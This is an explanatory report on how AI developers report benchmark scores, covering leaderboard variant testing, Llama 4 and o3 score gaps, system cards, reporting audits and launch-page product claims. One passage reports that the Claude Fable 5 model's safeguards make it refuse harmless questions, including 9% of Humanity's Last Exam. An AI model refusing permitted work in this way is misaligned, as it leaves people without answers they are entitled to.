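Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of two million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers had tested many unnamed variants on the site before a release and did not have to publish the scores of those they dropped. In a sample from early 2025, they counted 10 variants from Google, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies, and they disclose that Cohere's experience on the site prompted the study.

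They also ran an experiment on the live site, entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied, correctly, that the two identical entries had overlapping margins of error, so it had not measured anything wrongly. The margins were about plus or minus 21 points, and errors that large would make two identical entries differ by 12 points on average. But a developer benefits from these errors when it can keep the higher score and discard the lower one. With the same margins, the best of 27 equally good variants would score a little over 20 points too high.

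The size of the effect in practice is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the gain depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, a gain of 11 points from 50 equally good variants implies an s of about 5, half the error in the live experiment, which probably had fewer votes. Inflation of 10 to 20 points therefore seems more plausible than 100. That is enough to move a model past several rivals, though a model with a 20-point lead wins only about 53% of the time.

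Arena also argued that the inflation disappears as new visitors vote on the released model, and that helping developers find their best variant is good. It said its policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Arena's first public response did not address the discarded scores. Those scores would have shown the community how often each company's attempts turned out well.

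Fresh votes remove luck, but not the advantage of a variant that suits the site's voters better than it suits a buyer. Private testing helps developers find such variants and gives them more visitor requests to learn from. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests taken from the site. When 70% of the training data came from the site, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on the exam questions of MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena pointed out that an AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment does not show how much a model would gain with human voters. It is still good evidence that a model can improve a lot on one kind of request without becoming more knowledgeable in general.

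### Two models that differed from their published scores

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, credited the Maverick model with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That put Meta in second place, according to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The score did not apply to the Maverick that people could download, which was a different version and which Arena said it would test separately. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which that version gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. This suggests that Meta had tuned it to score well on the site, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

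Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental" and that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* covers a later interview with Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found his own company. LeCun said that Meta's team had used different models for different benchmarks and that "results were fudged a little bit".

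In December 2024, months before releasing its o3 model, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. The released version of o3 solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results for o3. Epoch AI used 290 problems and thought OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180. With those sample sizes, the gap is about four times its standard error. Picking the best of many runs would not produce a gap that large either. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing time, and the two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty. OpenAI had also tuned the released o3 for chat and everyday products. Both figures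 may well have been correct for what each organisation tested, but customers could buy only the released version.

Readers of the December announcement also did not know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Branford and Kraft argue that such a deal undermines the conditions for trustworthy testing. The deal does not show that OpenAI broke its promise, but anyone weighing the 25% result would have wanted to know who had funded the test and what access the funder had.

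### Reporting practice in late 2026

Arena has since fixed part of the problem that Llama 4 exposed. The current policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires developers that want a score before a model's public launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking. It also marks any score from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. In its 2025 reply, Arena had planned to do this only for developers that tested more than 10 variants at once.

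Developers may still test several unreleased variants, and Arena gives them the results privately. The earlier rules, dated 30 April 2026 in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, were largely the same. A buyer who waits until a new score is no longer marked preliminary avoids most of the effect of luck on it, but still won't know how many variants the developer rejected.

Outside ranking sites, developers choose which benchmarks to report. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it highlighted two programming tests, one cybersecurity test and one biology test (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, *GardenBench*, 2026). Anthropic had built the biology test itself. A developer may need to write its own test when existing ones are too easy, but buyers then have fewer outside results for comparison.

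### Why a benchmark is missing

In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain collected the published scores of four leading models and several Indian ones for *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The table gives the best score they found among the leading models and the scores of Sarvam-105B, the strongest Indian model in the comparison.

| Benchmark | Best of four leading models | Sarvam-105B |
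|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | Not reported | 90.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Not reported | 98.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.1 | 78.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | 11.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzles) | 30.2 | Not reported |

The benchmarks in the first two rows are saturated, meaning that strong models score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them, so developers almost certainly aren't leaving out weak results there. The gap in the last row is harder to interpret, because Sarvam AI may have got a poor score on ARC-AGI-3 or may never have run it.

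Cost is another possible reason. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite $26,000 for testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at its most efficient setting, and $40,000 for one round of testing nine models on nine benchmarks. They also cite an estimate that the cost of benchmarking leading models rises 3- to 18-fold each year. These costs could well deter a university or a small company, but they are a weak excuse for a developer that spends far more on training.

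Agarwal and Jain list four possible reasons for a result being "not reported": the developer did not run the test, ran it but did not disclose the score, left it out for strategic reasons, or considered the test irrelevant. They do not try to separate these cases because public records don't contain enough information to do so. A list of every test the developer ran would settle most cases, but few outsiders see one.

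Buyers who treated every missing benchmark result as bad news, as some economic theories of voluntary disclosure would recommend, would judge the leading models weak on MMLU and be unfair to developers that publish little. Agarwal and Jain found broad results from only one of 12 organisations whose models the Indian government supports, and they stress that the others may have capable models. When a result is missing, a buyer can ask the vendor whether anyone ran the benchmark and, if so, what the score was.

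### Evidence that selective reporting may be limited

The cases above are well known because something went wrong, so they are not evidence of how common the problem is. Independent retests are more reassuring. Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own measurements and found no significant difference for any of the top models it tested. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points.

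This rules out large exaggerations on that benchmark, but not small ones. With a standard error of 2.2 points, a developer's figure would have to be more than 4 points too high for the difference to be statistically significant. Picking the best of 10 equally good variants would add only about 3.4 points on average, even if the standard deviation of their scores, s, were also 2.2 points.

Independent tests sometimes produce scores several points lower than the developer reported. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55%. Epoch AI believes that different test settings explain the gap, but unreported prompts and temperatures make the exact cause hard to find. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a Gemini model for which Google reported 71.8% on MMLU and outside researchers got 65.2%.

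A broader test appears in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The researchers placed models and benchmarks on a single scale using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

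They then split 19 benchmarks created since 2024 into two groups: nine on which at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a score, and ten on which none had. The researchers estimated each model's capability separately from each group. If developers had tuned their models to the benchmarks they report, or had published only flattering results, the models should look more capable on the reported group. Putting both estimates on the same scale required one benchmark to belong to both groups, so the researchers repeated the calculation with different shared benchmarks.

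On average, models looked slightly more capable on the reported benchmarks, by 0.12 units. Leading models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals two or three months of progress. To check whether chance could explain it, the researchers divided the benchmarks at random many times. Depending on the shared benchmark, between 10% and 37% of the random divisions produced a gap at least as large. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence of strategic reporting or of tuning to particular benchmarks.

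With 19 benchmarks, the test could detect only a fairly large effect. A rough calculation from the average result suggests that the gap had to be about four to six months of progress to be statistically significant. The test could easily have missed inflation of a few points.

The grouping also makes some kinds of selection hard to see. A benchmark counts as reported if any of the eight developers published a score on it, so if one company hides a bad result on a test that another company reports, the test stays in the reported group. Much of the effect of selection could also cancel out in an average over all models if each company advertised its own strengths. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models did better than predicted on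 GeoBench.

The study is also limited because many scores in its data did not come from the developers. Epoch AI ran several of the benchmarks itself, including SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. Its scores would not reflect the luck in a developer's best-of-N figure or the stronger scaffold that may have produced o3's 25%. The study is therefore better at detecting models tuned to particular tests than scores that developers selected for publication. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the work and employs two of its authors, though the researchers have published their code. Together with the GPQA retests, the result makes very large and general exaggeration unlikely, at least among the leading models of 2025.

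Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret might make tuning harder. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explored this with a computer simulation in which six developers compete for 51 groups of customers, and funders, a regulator and the media respond to the results. When the simulated benchmarks became private, the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction shrank for most of them but widened for a few.

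The simulation is not evidence that real developers publish selectively, because the researchers built that behaviour into it. A developer's published score in each round is the higher of its previous score and the new measurement, so it can never fall. The researchers also chose the customers' needs and the abilities that each benchmark rewards, and these choices partly determine the gaps. They describe the simulation as a way of generating hypotheses. An organisation that is about to make its benchmark private could test this one by comparing scores with users' satisfaction before and after the change.

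## What model cards and system cards pass on

Buyers learn the conditions behind a developer's published results mainly from the model card or system card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the model card in 2019, when most models did one narrow job. Its examples were a model that detected smiles in photographs and one that scored comments for toxicity. A card would be a page or two long and would cover the model's uses, test results and limits, including how well it worked for people of different ages, sexes or skin types, for example. Reporting these results separately matters because an average can hide a high error rate for one group. It also lets buyers work out a figure for their own mix of users, as the law office could with confidentiality agreements and leases.

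This format suits general-purpose language models less well, because nobody can list all their uses. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues point out in *EvalCards* (2025) that the 2019 template does not specify how to link each tested ability to its benchmark, prompt and scoring rule. It also has no dedicated section for safety tests. Leading developers now report safety tests at great length, but they still scatter the testing conditions for their capability scores across several documents.

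### System cards in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, opens with seven points, all about safety. They include the model's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws and its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. OpenAI warns that some of its safety tests use deliberately difficult cases, so their error rates do not represent ordinary use. It also advises readers not to compare most scores with those in earlier cards, because its tests and graders change.

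Anthropic's cards have a similar emphasis. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its list of tests with those for the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The card for Claude Fable 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, Bike4Mind's page about an archived copy.

Google's cards rely more on other documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) has a table of scores with a column for notes, but the details of the methods are on a separate page. Google DeepMind's (2026) card for a robotics model released in July refers readers to the release post for the results and to another model's card for the limitations, so a buyer who reads only the robotics card sees neither.

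### Following a headline score

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in its first paragraphs. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with people. The conditions behind the score are split between the launch post, an earlier OpenAI research post, and a results page by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

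| Information about the 99.9% | Where a reader can find it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI used its own scaffold, with two changed settings | First footnote of the launch post |
| The score is the best at any effort level | Note below the launch post's tables |
| What the two settings do | OpenAI's research post and ARC Prize's results page |
| The effort level ("high") and the cost (about $19,000) | ARC Prize's results page |
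| The same model's best score with the standard scaffold (62.7%) | ARC Prize's results page |
| The margin of error | None of the three |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the benchmark's standard scaffold deletes the model's private reasoning after every action and drops the oldest messages when the record gets too long. OpenAI's scaffold keeps the reasoning and summarises long records instead. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score is 37 points higher with OpenAI's scaffold. The effort level also matters much less with that scaffold, where scores range from 96.7% to 99.9% across six effort levels, than with the standard one, where they range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

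Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard scaffold to compare models from different companies on equal terms. OpenAI's settings are those it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, so the 99.9% may better reflect what customers of those products get. A vendor whose own software discards the model's reasoning might get results closer to the lower figure.

The comparison in the launch post's table is harder to defend because it sets Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model that took the test with the standard scaffold. OpenAI had shown in July that the two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. So part of the apparent jump between the models came from the scaffold, although the rise with the standard scaffold, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

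Scores for competitors' models can be even harder to trace. The same post gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 84.3% on BenchCAD, a design test, against 95.9% for Astra. A footnote says the Claude scores reflect three modifications to the test and refers readers to Anthropic's system card for details, but it doesn't say whether Astra was tested on the modified version. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI used the official settings for Claude and rejected the changes Anthropic described in the same card.

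Other footnotes show that a score in a product's column may come from a version its customers can't buy. For two tests, the scores OpenAI lists for Fable are scores for Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes Fable and Mythos as two configurations of one model. Fable, the one for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. One of the two tests measures the ability to exploit software flaws, so customers should expect Fable to perform well below the published score on that test.

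These safeguards also complicate Fable's scores on ordinary tests, because the model sometimes refuses harmless questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Vals AI, an independent testing company, sent refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and obtained an overall score of 75.14%. Counting the refusals as failures lowered this to between 74% and 75%. Fable 5 refused 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The combined score suits a customer whose product also switches models after a refusal. For a biology company, the older model might answer a much larger share of questions than it did in the tests.

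### How often the conditions are missing

ARC-AGI-3 is unusually well documented, and persistent readers can recover most of the test conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines a much wider range of public test results. Its database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, including developers and independent testers. It contains 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric (the rule for calculating the score).

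Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For most tests, the researchers required only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of the model's output. For tests of agents, they also required the scaffold, the plan for running the test and the limits on the agent. No agent result included the plan or the limits. The researchers also compared 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider tested the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained none.

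The audit measures what reached the database, which is not quite the same as what developers published. If a developer gives the temperature in a footnote and the program that collects the score misses it, the audit counts the setting as missing. The zero for developers may therefore understate how much they disclosed. But a buyer who compares models on a public ranking lacks much the same information.

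In the audit, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of 28 descriptive fields, such as purpose and known limits, filled in. This is mostly because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database. The existing descriptions seem fairly full. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest 11%.

### When several organisations test the same model

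For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so buyers can seldom check one score against another. Even when two scores exist, they may come from different tests, because one benchmark name often covers several. Reuel and colleagues address this by giving each score a five-level path: a family of related benchmarks, a composite (several benchmarks combined under one name), the benchmark itself, a split (one part of the benchmark) and the metric.

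One example is the statement that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH, a well-known mathematics test. The full path for that score runs from the MATH family to the collection published by Artificial Analysis, then to MATH-500, its advanced mathematics part, and accuracy. A reader who sees the path can tell that the score does not cover all of MATH and who published it.

With the paths in place, the researchers could look for disagreements between organisations. They flag a result when

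(highest score − lowest score) / (top of the scale − bottom of the scale) > 0.05.

Reuel and colleagues could compare 181 results across organisations, and 94 of them (52%) differed by more than the study's threshold, which is 5 points for a percentage. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% among three organisations, a difference of 71 questions out of 500, which is far too large to be chance. Reuel and colleagues suspect different test setups, but the database lacks a basic setting for 95% of its GPT-5 results, so outsiders can rarely find the cause.

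The 5-point threshold is crude because it ignores the size of the test. On a 30-question test, two extra correct answers change the score by more than 5 points. The threshold also misses important differences near the top of the scale. Scores of 95% and 99% count as agreeing, although the first implies five times as many failures as the second.

Some disagreements may also be errors in the database. In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the software that matches different spellings correctly identified 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. Treating two benchmarks as one creates false disagreements, while splitting one benchmark in two makes independent checks look rarer than they are. In one case, two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the organisations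 may have tested different models.

Dhar and colleagues propose a simpler remedy with a similar name, the EvalCard, a short summary that puts the metric and the prompting method next to every score. They filled in trial versions from existing documents. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found a metric and a prompting method for all nine capability benchmarks. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they found no metric for six of 11 benchmarks and no safety results.

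### Reporting on dangerous capabilities

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its six-part checklist covers the threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the model to do its best, the model's results, the results of human experts or another comparison, and the conclusions. The checklist measures only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

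In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had helped write the standard, applied it to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully or partly met the criterion for at least one test. Descriptions of individual tests met fewer criteria. The best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. None of the three companies gave an example question, a full account of how it had prompted the model, or the results that would have changed its conclusion.

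An omission in OpenAI's reporting hid real progress between two of its models. OpenAI tested o3 and the older o1 on questions about problems in virology laboratories, using a format with one correct option per question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the format in its report but did not explain that the easier version might not distinguish the two models.

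Google left out a comparison with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added one, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts had answered questions in a harder format than the model had, so that comparison favors the model.

The study covers only three reports, all from before the standard appeared, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. Its most useful finding for developers may be that each report contained something the others lacked, so developers could make much of the improvement just by copying their competitors' better practices.

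### A transparency score that fell from 58 to 40

The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that AI companies became less open. Each year, researchers at Stanford and other universities score the companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover training data, computing, testing, and the use and effects of the models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024.

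The two averages are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators in 2025 and assessed several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted its own report. The earlier rise from 37 to 58 also reflected a change in method, because the researchers had begun to let companies disclose new information during the assessment.

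Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The differences between companies within one year are more reliable than the trend. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Most companies disclosed capability tests, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a buyer could not judge how much the overlap had raised the scores.

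### Late cards and changing models

A card helps only if it is available when people choose a model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, but its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared three weeks later, on 16 April. Google said in the card that a detailed technical report would follow once the model family was generally available. The fuller document that Reed and colleagues examined came out on 27 June, three months after people could first use the model. Reed and colleagues add that some other companies had published no report for their main models.

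Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, gives one date per card, nearly always that of the latest update, so it is hard to tell how often the cards are late. The entry for Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, reads "Updated 13 October 2026". OpenAI and Anthropic make changes easier to follow by putting a dated log at the front of some of their cards.

Those logs show how soon a published figure can go out of date. On 22 September, 19 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected its scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. A vendor that had copied the old scores into a brochure would have had to check the card again to notice the correction. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after publication, changing the effort level listed for the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a business simulation, from "max"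 to "high".

Sometimes the product changes as well. According to the change log in the *Claude Fable 5* card, Anthropic altered one of the model's safeguards in the same two days, so that it now passes certain requests to an Opus model. The newer Fable 5.2 works similarly. Less capable models answer many of the cybersecurity and biology queries that its safeguards flag, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

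A product name can also pass from one model to another. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card notes in a footnote that the model previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" had been renamed "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The old name now referred to a version from May. Anyone who had saved a score under the old name would have needed the footnote to know which model the score described.

### Why developers leave details out

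Developers seldom explain why they omit a particular detail, so some of the explanations come from outside researchers. McCaslin and colleagues consider security a serious reason, because a detailed account of a weapons test could help someone misuse a model. They recommend leaving out the sensitive parts, showing them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. A developer can also publish an example question with the pathogen's name removed. However, security does not explain why a mathematics result omits the temperature setting, and most of the details that the Evaluation Cards audit found missing would be similarly harmless to publish.

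Contamination is a related worry and a good reason to keep most of a test private. Reed and colleagues argue that releasing a single example is much less risky and still shows readers what the test involves.

Competition is a more plausible reason, since prompts and scaffolds take work to develop and rivals could copy them. But developers do publish them when it is to their advantage. In the Astra launch post, OpenAI printed the instructions it had given the model on FrontierCode, a programming test. It gave its fullest account of the ARC-AGI-3 settings when the standard scaffold was making its models look weak. IBM disclosed enough to score 95 on the transparency index and has stayed in business, though a company that isn't competing to have the best model may have less to lose. Where a prompt is valuable, an independent tester could inspect it privately and confirm that the developer had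 followed good practice.

Some details take more work to disclose than others. The testing software cannot run without the temperature and the output limit, so recording them takes almost no work. Summarising the paper that introduced the benchmark could fill many of the other gaps that Reed and colleagues found. Recruiting experts for a comparison, or rerunning a test under other conditions, is much more expensive. That expense may hold back a university but is unlikely to hold back a leading developer.

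Staff time may be the tighter limit. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, often with several teams contributing. Reuel and colleagues add that forms filled in by hand have not caught on, so their system collects the information automatically. But a developer that can produce a 319-page card can probably add a one-page table of test settings, which a buyer is much more likely to read than the full card.

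## How results become product claims, and how those claims fared in independent tests

On launch pages, developers turn test scores into claims about the reader's own work. They tend to leave out test conditions, turn a result on certain tasks into a claim about an occupation, change "can do" to "does", and give a product the score of the model inside it. These changes are easy to see in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) because it includes a full table of results and many of the test conditions on the same page as the claims.

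### Conditions that drop out

GPT-5.2 Thinking is the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT responses contained errors 30% less often with it than with GPT-5.1, and told professionals to expect fewer mistakes in research, writing and analysis. According to a note, the model had a search tool and was set to maximum reasoning effort, and other AI models checked the responses for errors.

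The share of answers containing errors fell by 31% with the search tool (from 8.8% to 6.1%), but by less than 6% without it (from 12.7% to 12.0%). A company that blocks web access for security reasons should expect something close to the smaller improvement.

OpenAI also cited a score of 98.7% on the telecom part of Tau2-bench, a simulation of customer support, as a demonstration that the model uses tools reliably over long tasks. According to a note, the testers added a short, generally helpful instruction to the prompt and left out the airline part because its answer key was poor. The retail score, 82.0%, appears only in the table at the end. A shop that bought a support agent because of the 98.7% score might see about 14 times as many failures as it expected (18.0% of tasks instead of 1.3%).

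### From tasks to occupations

The boldest claim on the page is that GPT-5.2 "outperforms industry professionals at well-specified knowledge work tasks spanning 44 occupations". This claim is based on GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI built. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a sales presentation (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. In the paper's speed and cost analysis, professionals took almost seven hours per task on average.

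The experts preferred GPT-5.2's work in 49.8% of comparisons, called a tie in 21.1%, and preferred the professional's work in 29.1%. OpenAI's headline figure of 70.9% combines wins and ties. "Outperforms" is still a fair description of the average, since the model won many more comparisons than it lost.

OpenAI kept the qualifier "well-specified" in its claim. This matters because a GDPval prompt contains everything the model needs to know, while an employee often has to find out what a manager wants and where the data are. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out hints such as where in a file to look, GPT-5 did worse.

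The number of occupations is easier to misread. GDPval covers self-contained computer work that ends in a finished product. It leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, proprietary software, personal data or extensive unwritten knowledge. An occupation qualified if about 60% of its work was digital. The public set has 220 tasks, only five for each occupation. A reader who concludes that the model can do 44 jobs makes the same mistake the law office made in its business case.

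Launch pages from late 2026 make similar claims on different evidence. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the September launch materials did not include GDPval. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised "a new standard for professional work". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It also scored 5.5 points more than Claude Fable 5.2, although OpenAI noted that Fable's results excluded nine tasks that involved a fallback model.

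OpenAI also said it believed GPT-6.2 Astra to be the best model in the world for scientists. The claim rested on a 9-point gain on Terminal-Bench-Science and a new high on the Vals Science Index, in which models interpret biological data and run experiments on a simulated system. These scores are good evidence that the model has improved at scientific computing and data analysis, but much weaker evidence that it has improved at deciding which questions are worth studying.

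### From "can" to "does"

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 completed GDPval tasks at more than 11 times the speed of experts and for less than 1% of the cost. OpenAI also said the model could help with professional work "when paired with human oversight", but the figures cover only the model's own time and price. They leave out the time and cost of having someone read the result and redo it if it isn't good enough.

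Patwardhan and colleagues had already worked out what this does to the savings. Let H be the time an expert needs for a task, M the model's time, R the time to review its work, and w the probability that its work beats the expert's. If the expert tries the model once and does the task personally when the result falls short, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H.

Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review the model's output. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times faster than the experts, and its win rate was 39%. If an expert reviews every output and redoes the 61% of tasks that GPT-5 doesn't win, the average task takes 360 minutes, so the expert finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without the model.

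The table repeats the calculation for GPT-5.2, assuming that experts still need the same time to do and review the work. The lower estimates count only clear wins as usable, while the higher ones also count ties.

| What the comparison includes | GPT-5, speed | GPT-5, cost | GPT-5.2, speed | GPT-5.2, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own time or price | 90× | 474× | More than 11× | More than 100× |
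| Review and redone work as well | 1.12× | 1.18× | About 1.2–1.5× | About 1.3–1.9× |

These savings are worthwhile but far smaller than a factor of 11. The formula may be too pessimistic, because an expert can often repair weak work instead of starting again. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5's losing work, and the experts most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. But the formula also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which occurred in about 3% of the losing work and could wipe out the savings from many successful tasks.

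OpenAI moved more directly from what a model can do to what it does in its September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra, which described the model as "handling the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". On OSWorld 2.0, the test of computer use in the same post, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. This is an impressive improvement, but a business that relied on Astra for demanding work because of these results would need a plan for the tasks that go wrong.

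### A model's score and the product built on it

Microsoft added GPT-5.2 to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI calls GPT-5.2 its most advanced model for work*. GPT-5.2 beat or tied professionals 70.9% of the time on GDPval, but that result may not apply to Copilot, which runs the model in Microsoft's scaffold, though a buyer could easily assume it does. OpenAI ran GDPval at "heavy" reasoning effort, the highest setting in the most expensive ChatGPT plan for individuals. It also used a research environment, and warned that the output might differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

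Copilot might do better or worse than the published score. It can draw on a customer's own files, which GDPval's tasks couldn't include, and this could help with work that depends on internal documents. But it might give the model less time to reason. Only a test of Copilot would show which effect is larger.

### The Copilot advertising case

Several months earlier, the National Advertising Division had reviewed Microsoft's advertising for Copilot. The Division is part of the US advertising industry's self-regulation system. It asks advertisers for their evidence and recommends changes, but it can't impose fines. According to the law firm Katten, the Division's annual report for 2025 describes a growing focus on AI claims.

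Some problems recur in the Division's cases. Apple advertised its Apple Intelligence features as "available now" before it had released all of them, and in April 2025 the Division recommended that Apple change or drop the phrase. A 2024 case concerned a demonstration of Gemini in which Google had shortened the waits between a person's requests and the model's answers, which made the demonstration look smoother than ordinary use. Productivity claims have a different weakness, since they often rely on what users believe about their own work.

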